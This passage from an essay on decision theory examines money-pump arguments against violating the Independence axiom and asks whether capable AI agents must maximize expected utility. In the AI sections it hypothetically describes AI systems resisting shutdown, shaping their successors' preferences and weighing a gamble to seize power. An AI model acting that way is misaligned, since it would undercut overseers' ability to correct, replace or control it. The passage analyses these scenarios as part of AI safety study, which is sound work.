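An agent with Allais preferences faces a further problem. If it permanently came to prefer $1M to A while still preferring L4 to L3, it would be vulnerable to the version of the pump in which C is nothing. It would therefore have to revise its preferences for each decision tree it faced, and that kind of revision is hard to distinguish from keeping to a plan.

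#### Putting the past into the outcome

Mark Machina and, in later work, McClennen propose that the agent can care about its own history. At the second offer, it would then be choosing between keeping $1M while sticking to its plan and taking A while breaking its plan. It can prefer to keep the $1M even though it would take A over $1M in other circumstances.

In Machina's example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. After the coin comes up for Abigail, she prefers to give Abigail the treat. Her preference seems sensible, and it depends on a branch of the tree that she can no longer reach, where the coin came up for Benjamin.

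Gustafsson accepts the mother's preference but explains it differently. He counts getting a treat fairly as a different outcome from getting it unfairly, so she cares about a feature of what happens now. He doesn't treat keeping a plan the same way. In his view, outcomes should count as different only if rationality doesn't require indifference between them, and it requires indifference to whether one is following an old plan. Any reasons the agent had for the plan have lapsed, and having once chosen it is not a reason to carry it out. A dislike of being money pumped doesn't justify distinguishing the outcomes either, because at the end of a typical pump the chance to keep one's money is a sunk cost.

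A defender can point out that the agent has no sunk costs yet when the exploiter asks for the fee up front, so an agent with such a dislike could refuse. Gustafsson replies that the agent already knows it won't keep what it has, and should treat it as already lost.

Without some limit on what counts as a difference between outcomes, any series of choices would fit any axiom, because one could always find some difference. Buchak makes a similar complaint about attempts to redescribe her agents as expected utility maximizers. If outcomes can differ in any way one likes, we can no longer infer an agent's utilities, or even its probabilities, from its choices. So she can hardly object to limits as such. But Gustafsson's limit is a judgment about what is worth caring about, and he acknowledges that it departs from a purely formal decision theory. Many people value being the sort of person who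 does what they decided to do, and it is difficult to see why that should be irrational if caring about a fair coin toss is not.

The other three approaches help a risk-weighted agent less. In the first, adopting a plan makes the agent unable to deviate from it, like Odysseus tied to the mast, but Gustafsson notes that this gives the agent an option that the original tree doesn't contain. The second adds a second-order preference for steadfastness, which he says should count among the agent's overall preferences. In the third, the agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to deviate, which doesn't help when it prefers A.

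### Paying willingly

Some defenders of Buchak might accept that the agent pays. The agent will take A if it gets the chance, and the fee buys the removal of that chance, which the agent wants. Gustafsson doesn't dispute that paying makes sense from the agent's point of view. The disagreement is about whether having to pay reflects badly on the agent's preferences.

The same agent will pay even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Suppose it is about to choose between L1 and L2, and a friend offers to tell it for free whether one of the first eleven tickets has come up. If the agent doesn't listen, it chooses L1, worth 1. If it listens, it will take A whenever one of those tickets has come up, so listening gives it L2, worth 0.9901. It would therefore pay up to $9,900 for the friend to keep quiet. An expected utility maximizer would never pay to avoid free information in such a case, because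 it expects to choose at least as well with the information as without it.

Comparing the agent's fee to a payment for ignorance connects the money pump to an existing objection to Buchak's theory, the refusal of free information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this refusal among the main worries about theories that reject Independence, in a literature that runs from I. J. Good in 1967 through Peter Wakker in 1988 to Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow in 2020. The comparison could be taken as a defence of the fee, since people do sometimes prefer not to know, but its connection to this objection does not obviously help the agent.

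The payment is also quite different from the ordinary ways people limit their own later choices. Someone who gives away their car keys before a party expects to be drunk later and to judge badly. The risk-weighted agent expects its later self to think clearly, want the same things and know more than it does now, yet it pays to stop that self from acting on the better information.

A more promising defence changes what the argument is supposed to prove. Rabinowicz (2006), in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments*, observes that a competent agent is exploitable only if it is disunified, meaning that it makes its decisions one by one instead of all together. Unity can be burdensome and inconvenient, especially when opportunities are spread over time. He concludes that these arguments show only that if you want to be able to make decisions separately without being exploitable,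 you had better satisfy the constraints. They don't show that the constraints are rational in themselves. He was arguing against Isaac Levi, who thought that such arguments have no force when they involve choices at different times.

Rabinowicz's examples are money pumps for Transitivity and betting arguments about belief, but his conclusion also applies well to Independence. An agent that satisfies Independence can make each choice as it comes, whereas a risk-weighted agent has to decide on all of them together and then stick to that decision, or else accept that it will sometimes pay. Gustafsson needs Preferential Invulnerability to reach the stronger conclusion he wants.

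### One bad case

According to Preferential Invulnerability, if even one possible situation would force an agent to be irrational, the agent's preferences are irrational in every situation. One objection is that almost nobody will ever meet Gustafsson's exploiter. Richard Pettigrew has raised a similar worry, and Gustafsson replies that there is no such thing as rational luck. If two agents have identical preferences and only one happens to meet an exploiter, it would be strange to call that agent's preferences irrational and the other's rational.

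Gustafsson's reply convincingly rules out treating the two agents differently, but someone who thinks that neither agent's preferences are irrational can accept it. On this view, preferences serve to guide an agent through the situations it is likely to face, and doing badly in one peculiar decision tree is a drawback to weigh against whatever counts in their favor. The reply doesn't by itself show that one possible failure is enough to make both agents' preferences irrational.

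The premise would also prove too much if some situation forced every agent to fail. Gustafsson considers a possible case in which an exploiter offers an endless series of trades, each giving the agent a little more money. The agent can stop at any time and keep its gains, but if it accepts every trade, it has to return all its gains and pay a little extra. Each trade looks worth accepting, even to an expected utility maximizer.

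He answers with a short proof. If rationality required the agent to accept every trade, the agent would foresee at the first trade that accepting leads to a loss. Rationality would then require it to refuse, which is a contradiction. Expected utility maximizers are therefore not forced to lose, although Gustafsson only sketches what they should do instead. Preferential Invulnerability passes this test, but whether it applies to Buchak's agent still depends on the word "force", because an agent that can rationally keep to its plan can refuse both of the exploiter's offers and lose nothing.

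## Must capable AI agents satisfy the axioms?

Some researchers use money pumps to predict what advanced AI systems will be like. Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed it. They argue that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility can lose resources for nothing, and that developers and competition will remove such weaknesses, so capable systems will end up maximizing expected utility. Writers on AI risk often add that these systems will pursue goals, gather resources and resist being shut down.

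Applied to Independence, the argument runs together four claims:

1. Violating Independence is irrational, because someone could exploit the agent.
2. An AI that violated it would actually meet such offers.
3. Training or competition would remove the violation, and not just protect the AI in some other way.
4. The resulting system would be goal-directed.

Gustafsson defends only the first. A prediction that capable AI agents will satisfy the axioms depends on the other three. If agents that violate the axioms would lose out, the prediction doesn't also require that they be irrational.

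### From rationality to prediction

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) objected that no theorem supports the argument. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives expected utility from the axioms, but its conclusion doesn't involve exploitation. Money pumps do involve exploitation, but they depend on disputable premises. Some commenters found the title misleading. One compared it to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions don't always hold. Thornley replied that, whatever people call the theorems, none of them proves that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility risks choosing a strategy it considers worse than another it could have followed.

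Thornley seems right about that, but his more useful point concerns Decision-Tree Separability. Gustafsson's argument requires it only as a claim about what is rational, whereas a forecaster has to assume that an advanced AI's choices will in fact depend only on the parts of the decision tree it can still reach. That assumption could be false even if Gustafsson is right about rationality.

Thornley's own counterexample is an agent with incomplete preferences. It has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and a dollar more or less doesn't change this. It might swap the egg for the album, then pay a dollar to swap back. It can protect itself by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Thornley argues that this rule never forces it to act against a preference.

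A commenter replied that such an agent will appear to outsiders to have complete preferences, because its past choices settle its later ones. Thornley agreed this would happen after a wide enough variety of choices, but thought it might take a very long time.

The rule doesn't help Buchak's agent, whose preferences are complete. In Gustafsson's tree, the agent turns down $995,000 if it refuses to pay the fee. It much prefers A to $995,000, so the rule allows it to take A. To keep its $1M, it would have to turn down something it prefers, which Thornley's agent never has to do.

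### Would anyone make the offers?

Another commenter on Thornley's post pointed out that an extremely powerful AI could satisfy the axioms in everything except some small matter that never comes up. Thornley said this objection differed from his. Adam Bales (2025) develops a similar objection in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*. He accepts that there are exploitation arguments for Independence, but doubts that immunity to exploitation would be worth much to an AI.

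An exploiter would have to know the AI's preferences, want to take advantage of them and control the goods involved. In the $5M example, the exploiter would also have to risk far more on the gamble than it could earn from the fee. Bales adds that people usually take advantage of each other through threats, fraud or better information, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect anyone against these. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, but boards still survive in competitive markets.

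AI agents may be easier to exploit than the comparison with boards suggests. Few outsiders can put a long series of proposals to a board in whatever order they like, but anyone with access to an AI model can question it thousands of times and learn how it chooses. Automation might also make small trades worthwhile for exploiters.

In the comments on his post, Thornley came to doubt that advanced AI systems would know in advance what trades people will offer them. Not knowing would weaken any charge that a risk-weighted agent is irrational, but it wouldn't protect the agent from exploitation. An exploiter who keeps the second trade secret can use the same two trades on a sophisticated chooser as on a naive one, leaving it with its original lottery minus $5,000. This can't happen to an expected utility maximizer if the offers reveal nothing about the tickets, because every trade it accepts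 raises its expected utility.

So an AI that violates Independence has a weakness that an expected utility maximizer lacks. The pressure to satisfy the axiom depends on how often others try to exploit this weakness and on what other fixes are available.

### Machines that keep to a plan

Resolute choice, in which an agent keeps to its plans, is one possible fix. *On The Independence Axiom*, a more recent LessWrong post, argues that an agent can drop Independence and avoid money pumps this way, and that expected utility theory is a poor description even of a superintelligence. It compares Independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to derive from the other postulates before finding that geometry is consistent without it.

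The post draws partly on updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a whole policy and keeps caring about possibilities that its observations have ruled out. It quotes a 2022 comment by Scott Garrabrant, who wrote that every argument for utility he knew assumed that agents stop caring about those possibilities.

One commenter defended Gustafsson by repeating his argument that a resolute agent must either act against its preferences or change them. The post's author replied that the agent does neither, because its preferences are about its whole trajectory and stay the same throughout. Such an agent is possible, but anyone who thinks it also has preferences over the options in front of it will raise the same objection again.

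The same commenter noted that a money pump can exploit sophisticated choosers who violate Independence, contrary to the post's claim, and the author added a correction.

The author's main example of a resolute agent comes from ergodicity economics, which judges gambles by how fast they make wealth grow over time. Commenters doubted that such an agent violates Independence. The author agreed that, for bets that multiply wealth, it chooses exactly like an expected utility maximizer whose utility is the logarithm of wealth. Another commenter observed that agents who satisfy Independence also keep to their plans. A convincing example would need an agent that keeps to its plan when a fresh evaluation would favor something else.

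#### An example from training

Developers often train AI agents by letting them attempt a task many times, scoring each complete attempt (an episode) and making high-scoring behavior more likely. They do this by adjusting the system's policy, which determines how it acts after each possible history. If they average the scores, training favors the policy with the highest expected score, which is an expected utility maximizer.

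Suppose instead that they want a cautious system, so they run each policy twice and count only the worse of the two scores. The average of that worse score is exactly Buchak's formula with r(p) = p², because if the chance of scoring at least some amount is p, the chance that two independent runs both do so is p².

If the scores are the agent's utilities, Gustafsson's tree gives these averages:

| Policy | Average of the worse score |
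|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 1 |
| Pay the fee | 0.995 |
| Refuse the fee, then take A | 0.9901 |

Training therefore favors refusing both offers. If other episodes consist only of a choice between A and $1M, the same scoring favors A, by 1.65 to 1. A policy that can distinguish the two situations will learn to take A when that choice is the whole episode and to turn A down after refusing the fee. This policy violates Independence, but the exploiter makes no money from it.

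Such a policy is resolute because training scores its plan as a whole. Other training methods estimate the value of each choice point from the outcomes still possible after it. If developers reapplied the risk weighting at every point, they would get a sophisticated chooser that pays the fee. A policy trained only on single choices might also fail when someone links those choices into a longer sequence.

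#### Computing a plan

Planning software can reach a similar result without training. Ordinary backward induction keeps only the best option at each choice, so in the small Allais tree it discards B before considering the tree as a whole. In *Dynamic Decision Making Without Expected Utility*, Thomas Nielsen and Jean-Yves Jaffray (2006) proposed a method that also works backward but keeps several candidate plans and compares them at the beginning of the tree. Here it would keep both A and B for that comparison, and the plan to take B would rank higher.

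Jaffray's method compromises between the agent's preferences at different points, so a strong enough later preference for A could still count against B. It is therefore less strict than pure resolute choice, but it avoids plans that another plan stochastically dominates.

It also takes more computation. A tree with twenty two-way choices can contain more than a million plans, and without Independence a planner can't safely discard an option just because it looks worse at one point in the tree. Bales gives the difficulty of computing expected utilities as a reason AI systems may not satisfy the axioms. But Independence makes planning easier for a system that searches a tree, and this may push the system toward the axiom more strongly than the threat of exploiters does.

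#### Do Gustafsson's objections apply?

Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to choose against one's present preferences. Even if he is right, that gives no reason to expect the trained policy to take A, since training favored turning A down. He could say that the policy's choices show what it prefers, so it prefers $1M at the second offer. In that case it never had the preferences he criticizes, but it still doesn't maximize the expected utility of money.

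His objections matter more for a system that works out what it currently wants at each step and then acts on that. Such a system might reason itself into abandoning a good plan. Whether future AI agents will work this way depends on their design and training, so an argument about rationality can't settle it.

A capable AI might also influence the design of its successor. Bales points out that an AI with cyclic preferences has a reason not to remove them, because a successor without them would spend resources on things the original doesn't want. A risk-weighted AI can have a similar reason not to adopt Independence. Suppose it expects its successor to face Gustafsson's tree. It would value a resolute successor at 1, a sophisticated one that pays the fee at 0.995, and an expected utility maximizer, which would take A, at 0.9901. It would therefore prefer even the successor that pays the fee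 to the expected utility maximizer, which satisfies Independence.

### How language models choose under risk

Experiments on current language models give some evidence about their attitudes to risk, but less about whether they satisfy Independence. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on all four axioms and found that models that reason before answering complied more often than those that answer at once. To test Independence, they asked a model to choose between two lotteries, mixed both with a third, and counted a violation if its preference reversed.

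They also told the models to maximize monetary gain, which settled the models' attitude to risk in advance. In their sample question, one option gives a 67% chance of $30 and the other a 67% chance of $20, and both otherwise give $10. The first option stochastically dominates the second, so Buchak's agent would also choose it. High scores on questions like this therefore don't distinguish Buchak's agent from an expected utility maximizer.

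In a separate experiment without that instruction, Tak and colleagues had a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, choose between sure sums of $10 to $100 and gambles with a 30% to 70% chance of winning. The gambles paid between 15% less and 15% more on average than the sure sum. The model switched sharply to the gamble at about the point where the gamble's average payout exceeded the sure sum. The researchers also estimated the weight the model gave to each probability. Plotted against probability, these weights were close to a straight line, as with r(p) = p.

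When a prompt told the model to act afraid, it almost never gambled, and the formula fitted to its choices gave little weight even to high probabilities. For a gamble with one prize and otherwise nothing, that formula is the same as Buchak's, so the model resembled a very cautious risk-weighted agent. The exact shape of its risk function is hard to infer, though, because it rejected nearly every gamble. The result mainly shows how easily a prompt can change a model's attitude to risk.

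In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found that all twelve models they tested were risk-averse. They described each investment by its expected return and the standard deviation of its returns, and made the model choose with a single token, so it couldn't reason first. This may be part of why their results differ from those for Qwen3-4B.

The models ranked investments consistently and rejected clearly worse ones. But adding a clearly worse third investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. Economists call this a failure of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition about the options on a menu that is different from the Independence axiom. The models' risk aversion doesn't show a violation of Independence either, since an expected utility maximizer who values each extra dollar less than the last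 would also be risk-averse.

Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model (trained it further) to have a chosen level of risk aversion, and its choices then closely matched the target. This may be the most relevant result for predictions. If developers can set a model's attitude to risk this directly, their decisions may matter more than pressure from exploiters.

Even a test with Allais-type questions could give misleading results. In the common ratio effect, which is closely related to the Allais pattern, people prefer the safer of two gambles but switch to the riskier one when all the chances of winning shrink by the same factor. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) discusses how random choice can produce this effect even in an agent that maximizes expected utility.

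Suppose such an agent chooses the safer gamble 88% of the time. Dividing every chance of winning by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four. In the standard model of noisy choice, the agent then picks the safer gamble only 62% of the time. It will switch from safer to riskier in about 33% of question pairs and the other way in about 7%, which looks like a systematic violation. Language models sample their answers by the same formula, so a better test would ask each question many times, without an instruction to maximize money. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) gave human subjects two sets of 13 lottery pairs, which include suitable common ratio and Allais questions.

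### What the axioms leave open about goals

Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the threat of losing things it values pushes an AI toward being goal-directed, meaning that it consistently does whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that these arguments don't show that advanced AI must be goal-directed, but do suggest that an AI that is already slightly goal-directed faces some pressure to become more so.

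However strong that pressure is, Buchak's agent already fits Grace's description. If r is strictly increasing, the agent always prefers a higher chance of a better outcome, all else equal. So, like an expected utility maximizer, it has a reason to avoid being switched off if that would only lower its chance of getting what it wants.

The two agents differ in the gambles they will take. Suppose each can have either a sure result with utility 0.3 or a gamble with an even chance of utility 1 or 0. An expected utility maximizer values the gamble at 0.5 and takes it. The agent with r(p) = p² values it at 0.25 and takes the sure result. This difference could matter a great deal if the gamble were an attempt to seize power, but the cautious agent is no less goal-directed.

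Satisfying the axioms also does not make a system goal-directed. In the discussion of his post, Thornley notes that a rock can count as having complete preferences, because we can describe it as indifferent between all options. It then satisfies the other axioms too.

Bales makes a similar point about systems that do act. Suppose an AI pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Its preferences look cyclic, but they fit a utility function that depends on which fruit it has at which time. The Allais choices can also satisfy Independence if outcomes include more than money. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows this by letting utility depend on what the other choice would have paid.

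Bales concludes that expected utility theory yields useful predictions about an AI only if we can first narrow down its possible utility functions. He suggests looking for evidence in current training methods, or in general reasons to expect simple utility functions, and a money pump provides neither kind of evidence.
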